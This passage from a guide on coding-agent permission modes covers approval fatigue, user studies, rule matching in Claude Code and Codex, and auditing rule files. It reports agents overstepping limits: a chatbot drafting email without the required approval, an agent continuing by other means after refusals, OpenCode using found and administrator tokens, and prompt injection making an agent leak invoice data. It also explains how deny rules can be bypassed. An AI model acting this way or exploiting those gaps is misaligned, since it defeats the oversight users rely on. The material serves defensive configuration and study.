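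Manual mode also often involved less approval than its name implies. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

Manual mode gives users the most control only if they read the prompts, and testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A developer who starts in manual mode and switches to bypass mode after an hour of prompts would have been better protected in auto mode. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks.

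### Frequent prompts or automatic review

To see whether users have better options, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting permissions in ordinary language or predicting them from the request. Eleven define their rules formally. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, either with ordinary program code that gives the same answer each time or by having the user decide. No proposal fully achieves low effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement together.

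They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes, and Codex. They concluded that these products often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they can't inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that permission to "Needs approval".

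Codex did better because its automatic review was a visible setting that was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. But the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review package installations while personally approving uploads.

Claude Code was not one of the five, but Michael and Roesner cite it as another example and say its auto mode uses a model to decide approvals for all actions. That overstates the model's role, since file reads, edits in the project and most calls that match a rule skip the review. The reviewers are also less opaque than the finding suggests, because Claude Code can print its full default rules and OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's reviewer in an open-source repository. Users still cannot be sure what the model will decide about a particular command.

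Written rules and sandboxes fall between the two extremes, but both take work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. Michael and Roesner's finding therefore applies best to developers who don't change the settings, since their realistic choice is between answering prompts and trusting a model to review commands.

### Matching the mode to the task

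The choice depends on whether someone will read the prompts and how bad a wrong approval would be. For the developer adding a phone number field, neither manual nor auto mode is a good choice while the agent can reach the production database and the cloud account. Once it can't, auto mode is reasonable for writing and testing the change. The developer should then apply the change to the production database as a separate task, approving each step in manual mode.

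Bypass mode needs a container or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable, which is hard to arrange because the agent's own login is usually inside. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything available in such a container, including the Codex credentials, and advises using full access there only with trusted repositories.

The table below adapts Anthropic's list of common setups and adds the closest Codex settings.

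| Task and environment | Claude Code | Codex | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing production systems | Manual | `read-only` with `untrusted` | None required; use credentials limited to the task |
| Exploring an unfamiliar codebase | Plan, without bypass available | `read-only` with `on-request` | None for reading; a container before running untrusted code |
| Making a small change while watching the edits | Accept edits, after a commit | `workspace-write` with `on-request` | None required |
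| Working locally with few prompts and no reviewing model | Manual, with the sandbox set to approve commands it confines | `workspace-write` with `on-request` | The tool's built-in sandbox |
| Running a long task in a familiar repository, with production out of reach | Auto | `workspace-write` with `on-request` and automatic review | None required in Claude Code, but a sandbox limits the harm from a wrong approval |
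| Running a fixed list of commands on a build server | Don't ask, with rules allowing those commands | `workspace-write` with `never` | The build server's own limits |
| Running unattended on a trusted repository in a disposable container | Bypass | Full access | A container or virtual machine, preferably without internet access |

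## Confirming commands one at a time

In manual mode, the developer decides on each command from a short prompt. When the agent proposes `npm test`, Claude Code displays a box titled "Bash command", named for the shell that will run it. The box contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a notice that the command requires approval, and up to four answers.

The model writes both the command and its description, so if it has misinterpreted the task, it may also misdescribe what the command will do. Anthropic removes these descriptions from the input to its reviewing model so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A person confirming commands by hand sees the description too, but should base the decision on the command itself.

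### What each answer does

| Answer | This command | Later commands |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Runs | Claude Code prompts again next time |
| Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *` | Runs | Matching commands run without a prompt |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs | The reviewing model takes over most approvals |
| No | Does not run | The agent stops, unless the user attached a comment |

When a user chooses "Don't ask again", Claude Code normally saves the rule in a settings file at the root of the git repository, according to Anthropic. The rule then applies to every future session in that repository, including sessions in worktrees. Permission to edit files, by contrast, expires when the session ends. The asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so the rule also covers `npm test` with other arguments. If the user chooses "Don't ask again" for several commands joined together, Claude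 Code can save up to five rules at once.

Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show every command the rule would allow. The prompt can show only the text of those commands. If a user saves a rule for `npm test`, later runs will execute whatever the project's test script contains at the time, without another prompt.

On most prompts, the user can press Tab on Yes or No to attach a comment. A comment on Yes reaches the model only after the command has finished, so it cannot set a condition on that command. For example, a user who wants a migration to run on the test database instead has to answer No and say so in the comment. The agent then receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

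A refusal stops only one command, so it may achieve less than the user meant. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe a practitioner who refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach. Until tools do so, the comment field is the best place for an instruction such as "do not try to read the password file by any other means", although the harness does not enforce it.

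### What the user has to infer

The prompt shows a command, but the user has to judge its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` does depends on a project file called the Makefile. The user would see the same command in a workspace where it deletes only the build folder and in one where it deletes the source code and the git history.

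Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the confirmation prompt gave the user too little information to make a judgment. A few reports had both problems.

They also reproduce a Codex prompt for replacing one word in a file. The agent had written a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who accepted would have given standing permission for a much wider class of edits than the one-word replacement.

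People don't always look for the missing information, even when it is easy to find. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players got `npm run analyze` wrong more often than any other command. It sounds like routine analysis, but in the game it ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script just above the prompt, and 64.7% of players still approved the command. Across three such commands with familiar names, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran an attacker's code.

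### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared manual confirmation with auto mode in a study it published when it changed Claude Code's default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

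The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
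| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A cautious developer might require both the person and the model to approve each command. In this study, that would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. In practice, the combination could do better or worse, because people might read more carefully if they saw fewer prompts, or less carefully if they knew a model had already approved the command.

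The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention over many prompts is called approval fatigue, but it does not explain most of the testers' failures. If they had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 800.

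### How far the result applies

The testers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and they were not working on real projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, though Grigorev let `terraform destroy` run on his own course platform because it sounded logical. In other ways the study should have made the testers more likely to catch the problem, because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was one that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. Many real cases are less obvious.

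It is also unclear how well the testers represent working developers. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his software blog.

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product that scored higher, and used the result to justify a new default. That does not make the numbers wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be chance. But the 89% score for auto mode depends on which dangerous commands the study used. Auto mode did somewhat worse in an earlier Anthropic test, where it missed 17% of real out-of-scope actions. The comparison also leaves out safe commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

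Willison finds the main conclusion convincing. He accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep a session safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The study shows that people clicking through prompts during other work are a weak check, and that auto mode is a much stronger one against obvious dangers. It did not test a developer who stops to study a single production change, so it does not show that models review better than people in general. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

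### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It interprets the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Anthropic also says that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

The approval rate alone cannot show this, because most commands are safe and a careful user should approve them. Suppose two developers each see the same 1,000 prompts, two of them for dangerous commands. The first is attentive and refuses both, plus another 28 because the agent is taking a poor approach. The second refuses 30 prompts at random. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the second has about a 94% chance of approving both dangerous commands. The tester study is more informative because it directly measures which commands people refuse. The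 rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since better agents would give users fewer reasons to refuse.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they don't simply accept whatever it proposes. But many of those rejections probably concern design, so the rate is weak evidence that users pay attention to safety.

Dangerous commands are probably harder to catch when they are rare. In Wauters's game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. The average player caught 66.3%, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The players and commands were different, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. The players' suspicion also led them to block safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out build files, 45% of the time, and a harmless change to an internal package server 59% of the time. Just over a third of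 players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

A developer could not work for long with that level of suspicion. In real sessions, after dozens of prompts to confirm harmless commands, users expect the next command to be harmless too, and they are nearly always right.

### Earlier research on warnings and permissions

Security researchers found the same problem long before coding agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of the main studies. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app listed before installation. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog out of habit when it resembles ones they already know. Akhawe and Felt found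 in a 2013 field study of browser security warnings that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. An agent's prompts encourage it because a dangerous command appears in the same box, with the same options, as the 50 harmless ones before it. Research on browser warnings suggests that better design can change what people do.

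The Android results also fit the testers' poor performance early in their sessions. Many phone users did not understand what they were allowing, and rest would not have fixed that.

Deciding whether to approve a coding agent's command is harder in one way than deciding whether to grant an Android permission, which names a kind of access, such as the camera or the contact list. A coding agent chooses its commands as it works, so the user has to figure out both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task.

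### How developers decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another read nothing because they had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

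Most respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at requests they did not expect (63.6%). Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access (98.1%), and most are less willing to allow something that does not fit the task (67.3%). Whether an action can be undone also matters, and one interviewee relies on backups and git to recover from mistakes.

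These rules of thumb are sensible, but Wauters's data shows where they fail. Players missed only 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that prints the user's cloud credentials. Printing a file is read-only, which is the kind of access people grant most readily. Yet 61.7% of Salerno's respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A user who holds that view can still approve the command if they don't recognize the file name, and a script called `analyze` gives them even fewer clues.

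Developers who review code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check approvals less closely.

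Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Telling a team about past accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to ensure close review.

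Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed, less often gave cursory approval to four kinds of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey cannot show that inspecting diffs makes developers more careful, and like the work of Salerno and colleagues, it relies on volunteers describing their own behavior.

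Both surveys also suggest that repeated approval may not show what a user wants. A developer who has allowed the same command 20 times may trust it or may be tired of confirming it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a standing preference, and 22.4% of their respondents refuse blanket permission altogether. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who could set rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask.

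With experience, many people move from approving commands to watching the agent. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Wu, Wermke and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt more often. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly building the wrong thing, but is little use against a deletion that finishes in seconds.

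### Showing the consequence instead of the command

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better confirmation screen improves decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who remembers the original restriction and knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

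Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
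| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's instructions, listed the exact transfer, and stated above the buttons that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It did not label this a violation, so the user had to decide whether it was one. The user could check the statement by opening the events it was based on.

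Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. The evidence that the rearranged screen helped is weaker. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

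The scenarios involved email, documents and purchasing, not shell commands. Half of the requests were malicious, a proportion high enough to put people on guard. Even so, people using the best screen approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, and they took twice as long as people using the simplest screen. Few developers would spend half a minute on each prompt in a session with 50 of them.

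A statement of consequences also has to be right. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program, which would supply these statements in a real system, gave no alert for 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. It reported six of those as cases it could not judge and missed the other seven. A user who has learned to rely on the statement might approve the missed violations faster than before.

### Making manual confirmation work

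The evidence favors asking developers to focus on a few decisions. The first step is to remove prompts that don't need a person, such as those for routine tests and builds, by using a sandbox. Codex and Claude Code can both run sandboxed commands without asking. Clicking "don't ask again" also removes prompts, but it is best for commands whose effects the developer would accept in any future session. A one-time Yes is safer for commands that delete or publish anything or contact a server.

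For the remaining commands, the developer can often see the effects before approving, because many destructive tools have a preview option. `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, and `terraform plan` lists the resources that Terraform would create, change or destroy. The developer can ask the agent to run the preview first and then compare the list with the request. The preview is worth repeating if anything has changed since it ran. When a command only names a script, as `npm run analyze` does, the developer should read the script, especially if the agent has edited files since the script last ran.

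It helps to review the agent's plan before confirming any commands, because developers seem better at noticing a wrong direction than a wrong command. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% said they intervene when an agent misunderstands the task or goes in the wrong direction, but only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. That may partly be because misunderstandings are more common. A useful plan names its targets, including which database the agent will change and which branches it will delete. This makes each later prompt easier to judge, because the developer can check whether the command is part of the plan. If it isn't, the developer can refuse it and ask in the comment why the agent needs it.

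The plan for adding a phone number field might say that the agent will write a migration, run it on the local test database and leave production alone. The developer is then more likely to notice a prompt that contains the production address, even without being able to explain every option in the command. To change production later, the developer can type the command by hand, much as one of Salerno's interviewees prefers to carry out justified deletions personally.

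## Writing rules that allow, ask or deny

Developers can make permission decisions in advance by storing them as rules. For example, a developer can allow the test command, require a prompt for every push and block force-pushes, and the harness applies these rules in every later session. Ordinary program code compares each command with the stored patterns, so a rule produces the same result for the same command every time. But the code compares only the text of the command, and it is often hard to tell from the text what a command will do.

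### How the harness matches a rule to a command

A shell rule in Claude Code consists of the tool name, `Bash`, and a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(npm test)` matches only that exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` matches every `git log` command. Anthropic advises putting the asterisk after the subcommand, the word that determines what the program does. `Bash(git *)` would cover pushes and branch deletions as well as `git log`. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` with or without arguments, while `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also matches `lsof`, an unrelated program.

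Agents often join several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line at the symbols that join them and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is on the built-in list of read-only commands. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, even one inside a loop. Claude Code also ignores a few prefixes when matching rules, such as `timeout 30`, which limits how long a command may run, so a rule for `npm test` still applies to `timeout 30 npm test`.

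Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a more specific rule gets no priority. If a deny rule blocks every command for `aws`, Amazon's cloud tool, an allow rule for the command that lists stored files has no effect. The order also holds across settings files, so a deny rule in either the developer's own settings or the project's overrides an allow rule in the other.

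Developers can therefore allow a broad group of commands and deny a few exceptions. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, which covers the company's Copilot CLI agent, gives the example of allowing all git commands except `git push`. Copilot CLI applies deny rules even when the user has allowed everything else. A pair of rules can't ban a broad group and permit a few exceptions, because the deny rule would block the exceptions too. To get this effect in Claude Code, the developer lists the permitted commands as allow rules and chooses "don't ask" mode, which refuses any other command that would have needed a prompt.

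Some shell text is too complicated to split reliably. When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it doesn't treat it as read-only, and it prompts in manual mode. It also prompts for any command longer than 10,000 characters. Salesforce's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, is stricter. Salesforce says it always asks about commands that send their output to another program or to a file, whatever the allow list contains.

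Codex compares the first words of a command with a list of words in the rule, and applies the strictest decision if several rules match. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a shell script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and simple joining symbols. Otherwise Codex treats the whole script as one command. A rule allowing `git add` then can't approve the rest of the script, but a rule forbidding a command inside the script doesn't match either, so the sandbox and the approval policy have to handle it.

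The same decision can mean different things in different tools, so a developer who moves rules between tools has to check what each decision does in the new one. An allow rule in Codex lets the command run outside the sandbox. Codex already runs tests inside the sandbox without a prompt, so for most projects an allow rule for `npm test` would remove the sandbox's protection without avoiding any prompts. OpenAI uses rules internally to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox and to block or require approval for specific dangerous ones. In VS Code, setting a command to `false` makes the editor prompt for it but, as Microsoft points out, does not block it.

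### A rule set for a JavaScript project

Suppose the project with the customer table is written in JavaScript. The rules below adapt an example from Anthropic that allows all npm scripts and git commits but blocks pushes. This version lists each allowed script by name, because a project's npm scripts may include one that deploys to production.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
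      "Bash(npm run lint)",
      "Bash(git commit *)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(npm install *)",
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Edit(package.json)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(git push --force *)",
      "Bash(npm publish *)",
      "Read(./.env)"
    ]
  }
}
```

If the developer saves this as `.claude/settings.json` and commits it, colleagues get the same rules. Claude Code applies the allow rules in a project's file only after the user confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder. Without that step, rules in a repository downloaded from a stranger could allow its own commands to run. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they only add restrictions.

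The agent then proposes five commands in manual mode:

| Command | What matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git status && npm test` | Built-in read-only list; allow rule | Runs |
| `npm install date-fns` | Ask rule | Prompts |
| `npm run lint && git push` | Allow rule; ask rule | Prompts |
| `git push --force` | Deny rule; ask rule | Refused |
| `node scripts/add-phone.js` | Nothing | Prompts, because manual mode does |

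The third command triggers a prompt even though half of it is allowed. The fourth matches both an ask rule and a deny rule, and the deny rule takes precedence. The deny rule matches only when `--force` directly follows `push`. If `--force` comes later in the command, the broader ask rule still produces a prompt, which is why it is useful to pair a narrow deny rule with a wider ask rule.

No rule covers the fifth command, so the permission mode determines whether it runs. The commands that match ask rules would still trigger a prompt in auto and bypass modes, but "don't ask" mode would refuse them.

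The ask rule for `package.json` supports the rules that allow `npm test` and `npm run lint`, because that file defines what those commands run. It prompts the user before an edit to the file, even in accept edits mode. It doesn't cover the test files, which the agent has to edit to do its work.

### Why allowing an interpreter allows everything

An interpreter such as `node` or `python` runs whatever program the command supplies, either in a file or in the command itself. A rule that allows every `node` command therefore allows nearly everything the developer's account can do, including actions that other rules are meant to prevent.

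Package runners have the same effect. `npx` runs a program from a JavaScript package and can download the package first. Claude Code does not separately check the program that `npx` starts, so `Bash(npx *)` covers any program run this way. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each combination of runner and inner command, such as `Bash(npx eslint src)` for a project that checks its code with ESLint.

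Package installation needs similar care. A sample rule in Zed's documentation allows any command that starts with `npm install`, `npm test` or `npm run`. The rule is convenient, but it would approve any script in the project and any package, including one the agent chose because of a planted instruction.

`npm test` can also run arbitrary code, since the agent writes the tests, but that code is usually easier for the developer to see. It normally sits in project files, where it appears in the record of changes, and in manual mode the agent must ask before each edit. Code in a `node` command can appear and run in one step. Accept edits mode removes most of this difference, because the agent can change a test and run it without any prompt. In that mode, the developer should treat an allowed test command as permission to run arbitrary code, and limit what that code can access.

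Interpreter rules are nevertheless common. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had a shell allow rule in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, about 97% of the people with a shell rule had in effect allowed any command. If they cover only people who had written a rule, about half of them had, or roughly a quarter of all active users. Both shares are high for a mode that many people choose because they want to approve commands themselves. The broad rules that auto mode ignores take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

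The rules probably accumulate because agents often write short scripts to inspect data or test an idea, and each script triggers a similar prompt. A rule that allows the interpreter stops these prompts, but it also stops them for every other script the interpreter runs.

### Why a deny rule matches text and not effects

A developer may block `git push --force` to protect colleagues' commits, but the rule stops only commands that contain those words in that order. Most effects on a computer can come from more than one program, and the same program can be started in more than one way. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft similarly describes VS Code's terminal rules as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

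Most deny lists have gaps. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real deny lists, depending on the kind of file operation, let through some of what they were meant to block.

An incomplete allow list causes extra prompts. A command missing from a deny list goes on to the next check, if the permission mode has one. In manual mode the user still sees a prompt, but in bypass mode the command runs, so gaps in a deny list do the most harm when people rely on it to make bypass mode safe.

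Deny rules are still worth writing because an agent doing ordinary work will usually write a command in the form the rule matches. The risk that it gets around the rule grows after a refusal, when it looks for another way to finish its task. Codex lets a rule include a justification, which may appear in the rejection message, and OpenAI recommends suggesting an alternative there when one exists. For example, "Ask the user to run this push" gives the agent an acceptable next step.

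File rules have a similar limit. A deny rule for `Read(./.env)` stops Claude Code's file tools from opening the file and blocks shell commands that the harness recognizes as reading it, such as `cat`. It doesn't stop a program that the agent runs from opening the file. The project's tests may read it to find the database address, so the rule can't guarantee that the agent won't see a password stored there. Keeping the production password out of `.env` protects it better.

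Patterns that restrict a command's arguments are especially weak. A developer might want to let `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network, contact only one website. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile because the same address can be written in many ways and a server can redirect the request elsewhere. It suggests blocking the shell's download programs and letting the agent use Claude Code's web-fetching tool, whose rules check the actual host name. Enforcing the restriction reliably also requires a sandbox.

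Developers can also write a hook, which can check the full command with any logic they choose and whose refusal overrides an allow rule. But it still checks only the text of a command that hasn't run yet. Actions that must never happen should be blocked where they would take effect, by a server that rejects force-pushes, a database login without permission to delete tables, or an operating system limit.

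### Enforced rules and instruction files

Many developers write restrictions in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the conversation with the model. Anthropic notes that an instruction in such a file, like "never push without asking", doesn't change what the harness allows.

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measures how many written security instructions could have been written as enforced rules. Yan collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and searched them for words such as "never", "must" and "do not". A model classified 870 of the matching passages as security rules and compared them with Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

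Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly a match is defined. Under the strictest definition, which gives 4.4%, the control must cover the same action, target, condition and approver as the written rule. "Do not run rails credentials" passes because a deny rule can block that command. "Commit and push only when asked" passes as an ask rule. "Never commit secrets or tokens" fails because permission rules can match a commit command but can't be used to check what the commit contains. An instruction to publish a package only when cutting a release also fails, because matching a command pattern doesn't show whether a release is under way.

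The wording of an instruction did not reliably show whether it had a match, and neither the file nor the harness marks the ones that did. A team may enforce the other rules with hooks, automated tests or server settings, so the study does not show that they went unprotected. The search found about two thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were small and recent. Still, most lines in such a file probably could not be moved into permission rules.

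Whether agents obey the remaining lines is harder to establish. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate, a model-free filter that blocked a fixed list of requests to a mock service. Four coding agents worked on small programming projects with their permission prompts off. Three of them (Claude Code, Codex, and the open-source agent OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) also faced four temptations: a way around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a planted package.

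Agents made a forbidden request in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five involved OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped. Because of a mistake in the launch script, agents with and without the file always worked behind a gate wherever one was available, so the comparison Dhuri had planned between the file alone and no protection never took place.

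The file seems to have had some influence. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. In the five runs with the file, which for these runs forbade using credentials that the task had not supplied, no found token reached the service. In one of them, however, OpenCode tried an administrator's token on the destructive route, and only the gate stopped it.

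In the ordinary programming tasks, agents interpreted the same rule differently. The file required a special key for any request that a client might send twice, so that a repeated payment would take effect only once. Codex applied this rule to parts of the program where the task did not require it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's interpretation was defensible, because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt.

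Dhuri concludes that the file "acted as advice". Dhuri built the boundaries and could list every forbidden request in advance, which makes the gate's perfect record less surprising. But the gate had one advantage over a deny rule for shell commands: it examined requests as they arrived at the service, regardless of which command had sent them.

### What people do with standing rules

Rules also depend on who writes them. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

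One group approved every action individually. A second saw only the actions that a reviewing model did not approve. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

Compared with approving each action, standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But people with standing rules blocked only 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for people who approved every action. After adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules did not clearly save time either, because writing them took some of the time saved by having fewer prompts.

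The main reason was that most rules left the decision to the user. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". In the group with standing rules, 148 of the actions beyond the task went ahead. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and the user approved the other 133 at a prompt.

People in this group approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Part of that gap comes from selection, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But selection can't explain why this group blocked less overreach in total, because the total includes the automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that an action they were asked about had already passed some check, but the experiment did not test this.

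"Ask" was sometimes a reasonable choice. Three of the categories contained both necessary and unnecessary actions, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have handled all of them correctly. Every action in the private information category went beyond the task, but people could not know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

These findings may not fully apply to coding agents because the money and messages were imaginary, the categories were much broader than a rule for one git command, and some people joined the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Yan found a similar result, 25.0 points, when counting only the people recruited before then. Developers may also write better rules because they know their commands. But an ask rule for `git push` still has the weakness Yan found. It guarantees a prompt, and the protection then depends on how carefully someone reads it.

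An ask rule suits a decision that varies, such as whether a branch is ready to push. If the developer would refuse a command every time, a deny rule is better. If the developer would approve it every time and can accept its worst effect, an allow rule saves their attention for the remaining prompts.

### Checklist for auditing a rule file

A rule file tends to grow one click at a time, so it needs review now and then, and always before the user switches to a mode with fewer prompts.

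1. Find all the rules. In Claude Code, `/permissions` lists each rule with the file that contains it. Codex saves approvals from its terminal interface in `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`. Copilot CLI keeps most saved approvals in `~/.copilot/permissions-config.json`, and GitHub provides the command `/reset-allowed-tools` to clear those for the current location.
2. Remove allow rules for the whole shell, for interpreters and for package runners. Where the work needs one, replace it with a rule that names the runner and the inner command.
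3. Check every asterisk. It should come after the subcommand, with a space before it. Exact text is safer still, and Salesforce recommends starting with it.
4. Read the scripts behind the allowed commands, and add an ask rule for edits to the file that defines them.
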